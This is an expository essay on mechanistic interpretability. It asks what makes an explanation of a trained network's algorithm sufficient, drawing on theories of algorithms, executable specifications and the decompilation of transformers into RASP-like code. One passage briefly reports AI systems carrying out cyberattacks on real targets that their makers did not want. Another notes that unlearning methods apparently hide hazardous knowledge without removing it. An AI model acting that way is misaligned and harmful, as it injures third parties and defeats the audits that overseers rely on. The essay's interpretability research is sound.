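# What counts as a sufficient explanation of a neural network's algorithm

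## Why a network's weights do not already answer the question

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the network does well on example data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm this training has produced. They have published explanations of networks that recognise images, add numbers or complete sentences, but they have not settled when such an explanation is sufficient. The first difficulty is that the program and its weights already describe the network completely.

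A network's weights, together with a short piece of code that sets the order of the multiplications and additions, fix the output for every possible input, and anyone with a computer can run them. Yet a person who reads through the weights learns nothing about how the network does its job. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines in an ordinary course, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They grant that the weights and the elementary operations amount to a complete description, but conclude that for now people understand networks best through the process that trains them. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the algorithm a particular network ended up with, because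 the same training code can produce networks that work in different ways.

Biologists have met the same problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that a full map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Researchers have better access to artificial networks, since they can record every internal number and change any of them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining difficulty to the complexity of training, since none of the process is hidden. They add that a map of the world at full resolution would be as big as the world and of little use. Their warning is for theorists of training, but it also applies to a weights file, which records every parameter of the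 network.

The description "it finds the second-largest number in the list" has the opposite faults. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has trained tiny networks on this task and published them in *AlgZoo*. The description is easy to read and remember, but it doesn't specify the steps. The network might rank the whole list and pick the second entry, or it might go through the list once while keeping track of the two largest numbers so far. A trained network also typically gets some lists wrong, perhaps those in which two numbers nearly tie, but the description fits a flawless network just as well. The criteria that researchers have proposed for a sufficient explanation are all attempts to state what is missing from the weights file, the description, or both.

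### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron with two inputs and the weights 2 and −1 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 when its inputs are 3 and 1. The weights stay the same for every input. The 5 is an activation, a number that the network computes from a particular input. A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without this step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

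The transformer is the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

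Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately, and Attn is the layer's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream's final value is its starting value plus the sum of the parts' contributions, so a researcher can ask what any one part contributed. This is a major reason interpretability work concentrates on transformers.

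An attention head computes a list of numbers for the current token, called the query, and two lists for each token it can read from, called the key and the value. It multiplies the query with each key and turns the results into shares that add up to one, which determine how much it reads from each token. It then copies the values into the current token's stream as an average weighted by those shares.

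In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark and has to close with the same one, and they traced how one of their networks chooses the closing mark. In an early layer, one neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and another has a positive activation on a double mark and a negative one on a single mark. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The head's query at the last token is always positive, so it reads from the position of the opening mark and copies the type of mark, and the network outputs the matching one.

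"Opening quotation mark" and "type of mark" are features here. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activations that goes along with a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with that concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that authors sometimes use the word for something inside the network and sometimes for the property of the input that it tracks. Features do not always correspond to single neurons. In ordinary networks, one neuron is often active for several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features in fixed combinations of many neurons. The extent to which this is necessary is again in dispute. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

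A circuit is the set of nodes and connections that together do one job. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues tested it with ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes. When they froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, the network still closed its strings. When they ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed.

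Ablation can also be applied to single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded which next-token predictions changed. For one weight in a network trained on children's-style stories, the changes clustered around words like "called" and "shouted". They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned. By their strictest test, on fresh text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse networks had a rule that held up, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most nonzero weights therefore had no reliable rule, even in the sparse networks, which were built to be readable. They also acknowledge that such a rule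 describes when a weight matters but not what it does there.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which later parts of a network partly made up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varied with the input. They compare this to a finding in zebra finches: briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. An ablation can therefore establish that a part is relevant and still leave several possible accounts of its role.

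### Function, algorithm and implementation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be described at three levels, a distinction that clarifies much of the disagreement about explanations. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) illustrate the levels with sorting in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a paper on AI consciousness. The top level is what the system does, which in this case is put a list in order. Marr called this the "computational" level, but that name confuses many people, and "function" is a better word for the pairing of inputs with outputs. The middle level is the algorithm, the steps the system takes to get from input to output. The bottom level is the implementation, the physical thing that carries out the steps, such as a laptop running Python or a person rearranging index cards.

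Bubble sort and merge sort compute the same function. Given the list 4, 1, 3, 2, bubble sort compares neighbours and swaps any pair in the wrong order, so the list becomes 1, 4, 3, 2, then 1, 3, 4, 2, then 1, 3, 2, 4, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves into 1, 4 and 2, 3, and then combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. An observer who saw only the outputs could never tell the two algorithms apart, but one who saw the intermediate lists could do so immediately. Running times would also distinguish them, because on a thousand names bubble sort may need about half a million comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than ten thousand.

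The same thing happens in transformers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They devised six procedures, four that sort the list and then check it and two that count duplicates, built each one into a transformer, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time. Sun and Toneva then compared the networks' activations, using a score that is high when similarity of activations does not distinguish two groups of variants. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. Because Sun and Toneva had built the networks, they already knew the right grouping, so this is a test of the score on an easy case. It does show that two algorithms that compute the same function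 can produce measurably different activations.

Chandaria and colleagues describe the levels as successive groupings. One map, $g$, sends each state of the implementation to a state of the algorithm, and a second map, $h$, sends states of the algorithm to the function. Both are many-to-one, so fixing the implementation also fixes the algorithm and the function. But the weights answer the question only once someone has supplied $g$, the rule for which internal states count as the same step of the algorithm. A weights file doesn't include this rule, and most of the work of explaining the network is finding one that we have good reason to believe.

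He and colleagues ask researchers to state the level at which they make a claim. "This model can complete grammatical sentences" is about function. "It first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the verb" is about an algorithm, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" is about implementation. In practice, the levels are hard to separate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the study of circuits as implementation, while Gao and colleagues present their circuits as algorithms. Both classifications are reasonable, because a circuit paper usually contains a wiring diagram and a few sentences on what the wiring accomplishes.

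Those few sentences can help predict where a network will fail. The function of another network that Gao and colleagues studied is to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The algorithm they found is to mark every opening bracket, average the marks over all the text so far, and print two brackets if the average is high enough. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Similarly capable networks with ordinary dense weights failed in the same way. Someone who knew only the function would have had no reason to test long nested lists.

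### What researchers ask of an explanation

Gao and colleagues say the field aims to reverse-engineer networks and fully understand the algorithms inside them, but it is less clear what would count as having done so. Simon and colleagues write that the field "does not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description. They find three working assumptions instead: that activations encode the variables of a computation, that layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms which people can to some degree understand. Sun and Toneva likewise find no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to researchers rarely specifying what their interpretation is for. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They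 think the right decomposition depends on the aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

There is no definition of a sufficient explanation, but people repeatedly ask for six things. A machine should be able to produce outputs from the explanation without a reader filling in gaps. The explanation's steps should match steps inside the network, because an algorithm can produce the right outputs without being the one the network uses. The explanation should account for the network's errors, so that its user can tell how often the network fails and preferably where. It should be short, and a person should be able to read it. It should also let somebody do something they could not do before.

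The weights file meets the first three of these demands, if only trivially, and fails the others. "It finds the second-largest number" is short, readable and useful for some purposes, but it fails the first three. Any explanation in between has to give up some of one demand to meet more of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the computation the network actually carries out, as the one requirement that cannot be relaxed, and attributes much of the field's difficulty to the tension between faithfulness and legibility. It also warns that an explanation stripped of everything inessential may lack variables that matter only on rare inputs.

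Two of the largest research groups have recently put more emphasis on usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it can solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Part of the reason is that AI systems have done things their makers did not want, including cyberattacks on real targets, and the investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

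Such an investigation or audit is only as reliable as the explanation it is based on. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can show that a network has a capability but not that it lacks one, which is why an auditor would want to look inside. They also note that these inspections are often incomplete. A researcher may correctly find that one block of neurons retrieves facts about Paris but miss other routes to the same facts. An auditor who then removed that block and certified that the network no longer had the facts could be wrong. In a similar case, Shone and Dunlap examined networks that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

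## What makes a description a specification: algorithm, pseudocode and code

Anyone who claims to have found the algorithm inside a network needs some idea of what an algorithm is, but computer scientists have not agreed on a definition. Gurevich (2011), in *What is an algorithm?*, argues that a fully general definition is not yet possible because people keep inventing new kinds of algorithm. Until the 1950s nearly all algorithms took one small step at a time, but there are now parallel, interactive, analog and quantum ones. The older kind, which he calls sequential, does have precise definitions. They differ on whether an algorithm consists of steps or of equations, so what a researcher is claiming about a network depends on which definition they use.

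### Steps or equations

Gurevich's *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000) defines a sequential algorithm by three conditions. The first is that the algorithm has a set of states, some of which are initial states, and a rule $\tau$ that turns each state into the next. A run is then a sequence

$$X_0,\quad X_1=\tau(X_0),\quad X_2=\tau(X_1),\ \ldots$$

The second condition is that each state is a structure in the logician's sense, meaning a collection of objects, such as the whole numbers, with named functions and relations on them. How the objects are written down doesn't matter. The third condition limits the work in each step. There must be a finite list of expressions such that the algorithm makes the same changes in any two states that give those expressions the same values. This excludes a procedure that inspects a whole graph, however large, in one step.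 It would also exclude an attention head if texts could grow without limit, since a head can read from every earlier token within one layer. Blass and Gurevich later extended the definition to parallel algorithms.

Gurevich illustrates the conditions with Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The state contains the natural numbers, the operation mod (the remainder after division) and three values that can change, $a$, $b$ and $d$. If $b$ is 0, the next step sets $d$ to $a$, and if $b$ is 1, it sets $d$ to 1. Otherwise it replaces $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $a$ mod $b$, both at once. Starting from 48 and 18, the pair becomes 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, and the last step sets $d$ to 6. Taking a remainder counts as one step because mod is part of the state. Gurevich also allows operations that need much more computation, such as matrix multiplication,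 to count as one step, and leaves the details of computing them to the implementer. *Exact Exploration* (2024) refines his conditions to cover operations that are undefined on some inputs, as mod is when $b$ is 0.

Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, objects to identifying algorithms with machines that pass through states. His example is merge sort, which he defines by an equation:

$$\mathrm{sort}(u)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } u \text{ has at most one element}\\ \mathrm{merge}\big(\mathrm{sort}(h_1(u)),\ \mathrm{sort}(h_2(u))\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

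Here $h_1(u)$ and $h_2(u)$ are the two halves of the list $u$, and merge has an equation of its own. A compiler can turn these equations into many different machines, including ones that sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at the same time. They all carry out merge sort, so Moschovakis sees no reason to pick one of them as *the* algorithm. The standard proof that merge sort needs at most $n\log_2 n$ comparisons for $n$ elements (with the logarithm rounded up) doesn't depend on the order in which the halves are sorted.

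Moschovakis therefore proposes that an algorithm is a system of equations together with a function that reads the output off their solution, which he calls a recursor. The solution is found by starting with functions that have no values, applying the equations repeatedly, and keeping the values that each round adds. A machine implements the recursor if, roughly, the recursor's abstract computation embeds in the machine's actual one. Moschovakis accepts that some algorithms in his broader sense have no implementation, because a recursor may include an operation such as checking whether any member of an infinite set has some property.

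In his 2011 article, Gurevich replies that nobody computes by solving equations in this way. Take the equations $x^0=1$ and $x^{y+1}=x\cdot x^y$, which define exponentiation for positive $x$. A programmer gets $3^2$ by unfolding it into $3\cdot 3^1$, then $3\cdot 3\cdot 3^0$, which is 9. The recursor's process fills in $x^0$ for every $x$, then $x^1$ for every $x$, then $x^2$ for every $x$, with no rule for when to stop and read off the 9. Gurevich thinks recursors are useful for analysing algorithms but sees no good reason to call them algorithms. Moschovakis did have a point about merge sort, however. In *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms* (2020), Börger and Schewe acknowledge that Gurevich's original theory does not cover recursive algorithms, and extend it to cover them.

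The more useful definition for explaining a network depends on the claim. "It sorts the two halves and then merges them" describes an order of events, so it needs a definition that includes states. A researcher can look for that order in successive layers. But if the network sorts both halves in the same layer, a program that sorts the left half first would misdescribe it. An equation that does not specify the order would be more accurate.

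Gurevich and Moschovakis do agree that an algorithm is relative to a set of given operations, and for networks this may matter more than their dispute. If "find the second-largest" is a given operation, the earlier description "it finds the second-largest number in the list" is a complete algorithm with one step. If the given operations are comparing two numbers and storing a number, the description isn't an algorithm, because nothing in it relates the answer to comparisons. A researcher's claim to have found a network's algorithm therefore means very little without a list of the algorithm's basic operations.

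### Two versions of Euclid's algorithm

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's algorithm that differ only in their basic operations. In outline, the subtracting version is

```
until y = 0:
    as long as x ≥ y, take y away from x
    swap x and y
answer: x
```

and the mod version is

```
until y = 0:
    replace (x, y) with (y, x mod y)
answer: x
```

Run on 48 and 18, they go as follows.

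| Pass | Subtracting version | Mod version | New x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 − 18 = 30, 30 − 18 = 12 | 48 mod 18 = 12 | 18, 12 |
| 2 | 18 − 12 = 6 | 18 mod 12 = 6 | 12, 6 |
| 3 | 12 − 6 = 6, 6 − 6 = 0 | 12 mod 6 = 0 | 6, 0 |

Both answer 6, after five subtractions in one case and three remainders in the other, and they agree at the end of every pass.

To relate the two, Seiller represents an algorithm as a finite diagram of points and arrows. Each point is a stage of the computation, and each arrow is labelled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if we can obtain it by choosing a small program for each label and replacing the arrows with these programs. Seiller calls this "glueing". One operation in the mod version is "mod", which repeated subtraction can compute. Replacing "mod" with repeated subtraction gives the subtracting version, so every program that implements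 the subtracting version also implements the mod version.

A program can implement the mod version without implementing the subtracting version. For example, it might compute 48 mod 18 by long division: 18 goes into 48 twice, twice 18 is 36, and 48 minus 36 is 12. This program never produces the intermediate value 30 and doesn't subtract repeatedly, so it doesn't implement the subtracting version. The subtracting version is a more detailed form of the mod version, and a single program can implement both.

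This differs from an older and perhaps more natural idea, that an algorithm is a class of programs that are all essentially the same. Yanofsky developed that idea in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* but conceded that whether two programs belong together is subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise version of it can succeed. They point out that most mathematicians would use the name "the Euclidean algorithm" for both the version that divides and the version that subtracts, and usually give the one that divides, although Euclid subtracted. Yet the subtracting version is slower, and a child who has not learned to divide can carry it out. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so there the difference disappears.

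They also argue that the answer depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program computes $g(x)$, stores the result and feeds it to $f$, while another recomputes each character of $g(x)$ whenever $f$ needs it. The second program can use much less memory but may take much longer. Someone short of memory would consider these different algorithms, but someone with plenty of memory and time may consider them two ways of writing the same one.

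Their other main objection is that small changes add up. Quicksort splits a list around a chosen element, the pivot, and a common variant uses the median of three elements as the pivot. Most people would still call it quicksort if it used the median of five elements, or seven. But if we increase the number until the pivot is the median of the entire list, choosing it is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would call that quicksort. Yanofsky's definition requires that if each program in a chain has the same algorithm as the next, the first and last programs also have the same algorithm.

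These arguments seem decisive against a single standard of sameness for all purposes, but they don't count against an explicitly stated one, such as Gurevich's own equivalence, under which two algorithms must have the same states, initial states and next-step rule. A researcher can therefore say that a network "uses Euclid's algorithm" as long as they specify which operations and intermediate values it must share with Euclid's. Otherwise, two people could agree about every activation and still disagree about the network's algorithm.

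### When pseudocode is incomplete

Both versions above are pseudocode, and the mod version is incomplete because it doesn't define "mod" or specify what kind of thing $x$ and $y$ are. Blass and colleagues describe a variant in which the remainder is the distance to the *nearest* multiple. The nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, so the first remainder is 6 instead of 12. The pair goes from 48 and 18 to 18 and 6, then to 6 and 0, and the algorithm finishes after two passes. This variant has the same written text and gives the same answer, but produces different intermediate values.

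For other inputs, even the answer depends on the missing definitions. Given 48 and −18, the subtracting version never stops, because subtracting −18 makes $x$ larger, while the mod version returns −6 when written in Python. Seiller's claim that one version implements the other therefore depends on choosing the right domain. Euclid also applied the procedure to lengths, and Gurevich observes that it never stops if the two lengths have no common measure. The side and diagonal of a square are one such pair.

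Seiller deals with the gap by distinguishing three kinds of algorithm. A *syntactic* algorithm is the bare diagram, whose labels are only names. A *semantically specified* algorithm adds a domain, such as the natural numbers, and a definite operation on it for each label. This settles what "mod" does, but it makes Euclid's algorithm for whole numbers and for polynomials two different algorithms, because their domains differ. A *logically specified* algorithm replaces the definite domain with axioms that the operations have to satisfy. Whole numbers and polynomials both satisfy the relevant axioms, so the two count as one algorithm again, although somebody still has to choose a domain to run it.

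Pseudocode normally gives only the diagram and leaves the reader to supply the rest. Blass and colleagues consider it even less precise than C, where the compiler chooses the order of some operations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, deliberately leave "computational model" without sharp boundaries and list pseudocode among its typical examples, next to Turing machines and Python programs. But they require that the model has identifiable variables and that we can work out what would happen if we changed one. They exclude recursive functions, which in their view capture only what is computable, so they would presumably resist Moschovakis's proposal.

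The two positions are compatible if we look at the operations one by one. Everybody means the same thing by "mod" for positive whole numbers, so pseudocode that uses it for them does no harm. But explanations of networks often contain operations without such a fixed meaning. The bracket network, for example, closes a Python list with two brackets if its average of opening marks is "high enough". Suppose each opening bracket adds a mark of 1 and "high enough" means above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets then comes out right at ten tokens, where the average is 0.2, and wrong at twenty, where it is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.08, the list of twenty tokens comes out right, but a flat list of ten tokens, whose one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, gets a bracket too many. The description omits the threshold, which determines which lists the network fails on, so a person or a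 language model asked to carry out the description would have to guess it.

### Specifications for software and for trained networks

Most computer science writing on specifications concerns software that doesn't exist yet. In *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, Fuchs (1992) says a specification should describe the required behaviour of a future system. He considers a system correct if it does what its users intend, including what they never stated. Such a specification is normative, meaning that if the program doesn't match it, programmers have to fix the program, unless the users decide that the specification failed to capture what they wanted.

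A specification of a trained network describes what the network already does, so if the two disagree, the specification is wrong. For example, a network trained to find the second-largest number in a list might give the wrong answer when two numbers nearly tie. "Return the second-largest number" correctly states the task, so these errors are a bug in the network. But the same sentence is false as a description of what the network does on those lists, and a researcher can correct it only by describing the errors.

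Developers usually have intentions about a network's outputs, so it makes sense to say that a network fails at its task, but they rarely have intentions about its steps. If a programmer had written the bracket program, we could ask whether they meant to count brackets and averaged them by mistake, or meant to average and didn't think about long lists. Nobody intended either for the trained network, so there is no fact about which step is the bug. We can only ask which description matches what the network does over more inputs and in more detail.

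The two kinds of specification also differ in how much they may leave open. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, the software writer Hillel Wayne treats a specification as a set of possible programs. For example, a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres allows a website or a phone app, and a conversion factor of 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Wayne calls a specification sufficient when the person who asked would be satisfied with any reasonable program in the set. Nobody requested a trained network's algorithm, so the nearest equivalent is someone who will use the explanation. An auditor who needs to know where a network fails should reject a description that also fits programs that fail elsewhere.

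### Whether a specification has to be executable

A descriptive specification is only useful if people can find out whether it is true, and this is the main motive for wanting it to run. The argument that it must run has three premises:

1. A specification fixes the output for each input in its domain.
2. It fixes the output only if someone can derive the output from it mechanically, without having to judge what it means.
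3. Deriving outputs mechanically is running the specification.

If all three are true, then a specification has to be executable.

The first premise, that a specification fixes every output, is false for software, where people leave some outputs open on purpose. Fuchs discusses an example from Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones, who had argued against executable specifications in 1989. A specification of sorting may allow records with the same key to appear in any order. The records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) then have two acceptable orders, and the programmer can choose either. A trained network with fixed weights and no randomness produces only one of these orders, so a description that allows both would be true but would omit something the network does. The premise is therefore reasonable as a condition on complete descriptions of a network, provided the description states its domain.

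The second premise is more doubtful. "Return the sorted list" fixes the output for 4, 1, 3, 2 without giving any steps. Hayes and Jones similarly specify the greatest common divisor as a common divisor that no other common divisor exceeds. They thought specifications should state such properties and leave out the detail needed to run them, partly because programmers might otherwise copy a specification's structure even where it was a bad design. Fuchs answered by making their examples run. His program for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 tries the numbers up to 48, finds that 1, 2, 3 and 6 divide both, and picks 6. His sorting program generates rearrangements of the list until it reaches one that is in order. In each case he added only a general search method and, where necessary, a limit to ensure that the search stops.

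The outputs in these examples can be derived after all, so the examples don't refute the premise. The halting problem does refute it. The description "Answer yes if the given program eventually stops, and no otherwise" fixes an answer for every program, but Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure gets all the answers right. A description can therefore fix an output without giving us a way to derive it. Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) contains a related example in TLA+, a language for specifying software. It specifies a program that settles the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. Writing the specification required knowing what would count as the right answer, but not how to find it.

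Anyone can compute a network's outputs by running its weights, so halting problems don't arise. But this only guarantees that *some* program produces the outputs, and a researcher's description might still be too vague to produce any. The better reason to require that outputs follow mechanically from a description is that we can then test it. Gurevich remarks that nobody can experiment with a specification that doesn't execute. Fuchs notes that no formal method can check a formal specification against people's informal wishes, so people need to see the specification run. The comparison is easier for a description of a network, because the network already exists. We can run both on inputs that nobody chose to make them agree, and count the differences. If a reader has to interpret the description first, they may interpret it so that it fits.

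One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. To test whether a network sorts, a program can confirm that the network's output is in order and contains the right elements, without doing any sorting itself. That is enough to test a claim about the network's function, but it doesn't let anyone predict an output before running the network. Some exact definitions don't directly provide even a check. Hayes and Jones define an approximate square root of $x$ as a number within 0.01 of a real number $r$ with $r^2=x$. Fuchs objects that one cannot use this definition to test a proposed answer. A person who knows some mathematics can still test one. For example, 1.41 qualifies as an approximate square root of 2 because $1.40^2=1.96$ is too small and $1.42^2=2.0164$ is too large. But that test relies on knowledge of real numbers that the definition doesn't supply. Fuchs adds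 that this method fails in areas where people's background knowledge differs. Descriptions of language models are surely one such area.

Hayes and Jones also preferred proofs to test runs because a proof can cover every input, which is a good reason not to treat running a description as the only test of it. But a proof, like a program, needs operations with exact meanings, so a description that depends on a phrase like "high enough" is too vague for either.

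The third premise is correct that deriving outputs mechanically amounts to running the specification. But when Fuchs runs "return the sorted list", the steps come from the search rather than the sentence. They give no reason to think that a network which sorts four numbers goes through their 24 rearrangements. An executable specification can therefore describe the function without containing any information about the algorithm.

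An exact description can also be executable only in principle. Twenty numbers have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ rearrangements, so a computer that checked a billion per second would need 77 years to check them all. Other exact algorithms cannot run on a digital computer at all. Gurevich describes one that finds where a continuous function comes close to zero by repeatedly halving an interval of real numbers, which a digital computer can only approximate. Reisig, in *The Expressive Power of Abstract-State Machines*, shows that algorithms in Gurevich's sense extend far beyond the computable ones. So an exact description may be impossible to run, or too slow to compare with a network on many inputs.

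Programmers are again debating whether an executable specification has to be code, now that they ask language models to write programs from written specifications. The blog Haskell for all argues that a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very similar. Wayne disagrees, arguing that if more than one program satisfies a specification, the specification is distinct from each of them. For networks, I think Wayne's distinction is the more important point, because code usually includes details that its author doesn't want to claim.

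A Python function that finds the second-largest number in a list goes through the list from left to right because a loop needs some order, but a transformer may compare all the numbers at once. Anyone who uses the function as an explanation has to specify which lines are claims about the network and which are there only to make the code run.

Seiller's diagram for merge sort shows that a description can be executable without this surplus. One of its arrows is labelled "sort both halves" and doesn't specify an order. A program implements the diagram whether it sorts the left half first, the right half first or both together. Anyone can run the diagram by picking an order, and the choice doesn't affect the output.

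### Why running is not enough

A table of the greatest common divisors of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 rows. It is exact and executable, and its row for 48 and 18 contains a 6. But it doesn't show how that row is related to the row for 18 and 12, and it doesn't cover numbers above 100. For text, such a table would also be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, listing every 20-token input would take about $10^{94}$ rows.

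Saying why a table is a different algorithm is harder than it looks. Blass and colleagues consider a decision tree that reads six yes-or-no values in turn, using each to choose which to read next, and then looks up its answer. They compare it with a table that reads all 63 values in the tree and has an entry for each of their $2^{63}$ combinations. If each program does all its work in a single step, both take any given state to the same next state, so Gurevich's definition treats them as equivalent. Blass and colleagues accept this, and say that anyone who cares about the difference should include it in the states, for instance by recording which values the program has read. Researchers make a similar choice when they decide which of a network's activations an explanation has to account for. If it has to account only for inputs and outputs, a table will do as well as any algorithm.

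A distilled copy is a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the first. It can be run, may be much smaller, and, unlike a table, gives outputs for inputs outside its training data. But it might use a different algorithm. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting transformers gave nearly the same outputs, so a copy trained on a sorting network's outputs could learn to count instead. Even if the copy used the same algorithm, its weights would still need explaining.

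The original weights do not have that defect, since they run and match the network at every step. Seiller grants that if we take a network's matrix operations as the given operations, the network is an algorithm for itself, but regards such a description as uninformative and would also require an algorithm to be much shorter than the program that implements it. Another problem is that the weights contain no claim that could turn out to be false, because they describe the network correctly whether it averages its bracket marks or counts them. Someone who says that it averages them has ruled out counting, and an experiment on long lists could prove them wrong.

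## Programs recovered from trained transformers

In 2026 two research groups published code that they had recovered from transformers trained by standard methods. Anyone can run this code and compare it with the network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turned entire small transformers into short programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions for individual attention heads in larger transformers.

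Earlier work mostly turned programs into transformers or changed the network to make its program easier to recover. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language that imitates the transformer. According to Bau Lab's *RASP*, it has one kind of instruction for selecting and combining tokens and another for processing each token separately. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes an attempt to train a model that recovers the programs from those weights. But compiled weights mirror a program by construction, and trained weights need not. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trained a modified transformer that can be converted into a readable program, and *Weights to Code* (2026) took a similar approach with a "Discrete Transformer". MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues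 published in 2024, worked on recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a state forward. It converted networks trained on algorithmic tasks into finite state machines, searched for formulas that fit them, and wrote the formulas as Python code.

### The operations of D-RASP

Huang and colleagues call their language D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP". A variable in D-RASP holds a list of numbers for each position in the input. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` has a 1 in the entry for the token there and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` encodes the position's number in the same way. Programs build everything else using four operations.

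`select` gives a score to each pair of positions. From a query variable $q$, a key variable $k$ and a matrix $A$, it computes how strongly position $i$ should read from position $s$:

$$\alpha(i,s)=q(i)^\top A\,k(s)$$

If $q$ and $k$ are both `token` and $A$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. A simpler form of `select` scores the keys without a query.

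`aggregate` turns the scores into shares, as an attention head does, and uses them to average another variable $w$ over the current and earlier positions:

$$v(i)=\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,w(j),\qquad a_{i,j}=\frac{e^{\alpha(i,j)}}{\sum_{s\le i}e^{\alpha(i,s)}}$$

The highest score gets nearly the whole share when the scores are far apart, and the result is a plain average when there are no scores.

The other two operations are `element_wise_op`, which applies a function to each position separately, and `project`, which multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The program adds up the scores from `project` to make its prediction. `select` and `aggregate` together correspond to an attention head, and `element_wise_op` corresponds to a block of ordinary neurons.

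### An exact translation

The main obstacle to translating a transformer into these operations is layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each block. It subtracts the mean from the numbers in the residual stream and divides by their standard deviation, so the effect of one contribution to the stream depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that they can replace the varying standard deviation with a constant, absorbed here into $\gamma'$, without noticeably changing the network's outputs:

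$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta\quad\longrightarrow\quad(x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta$$

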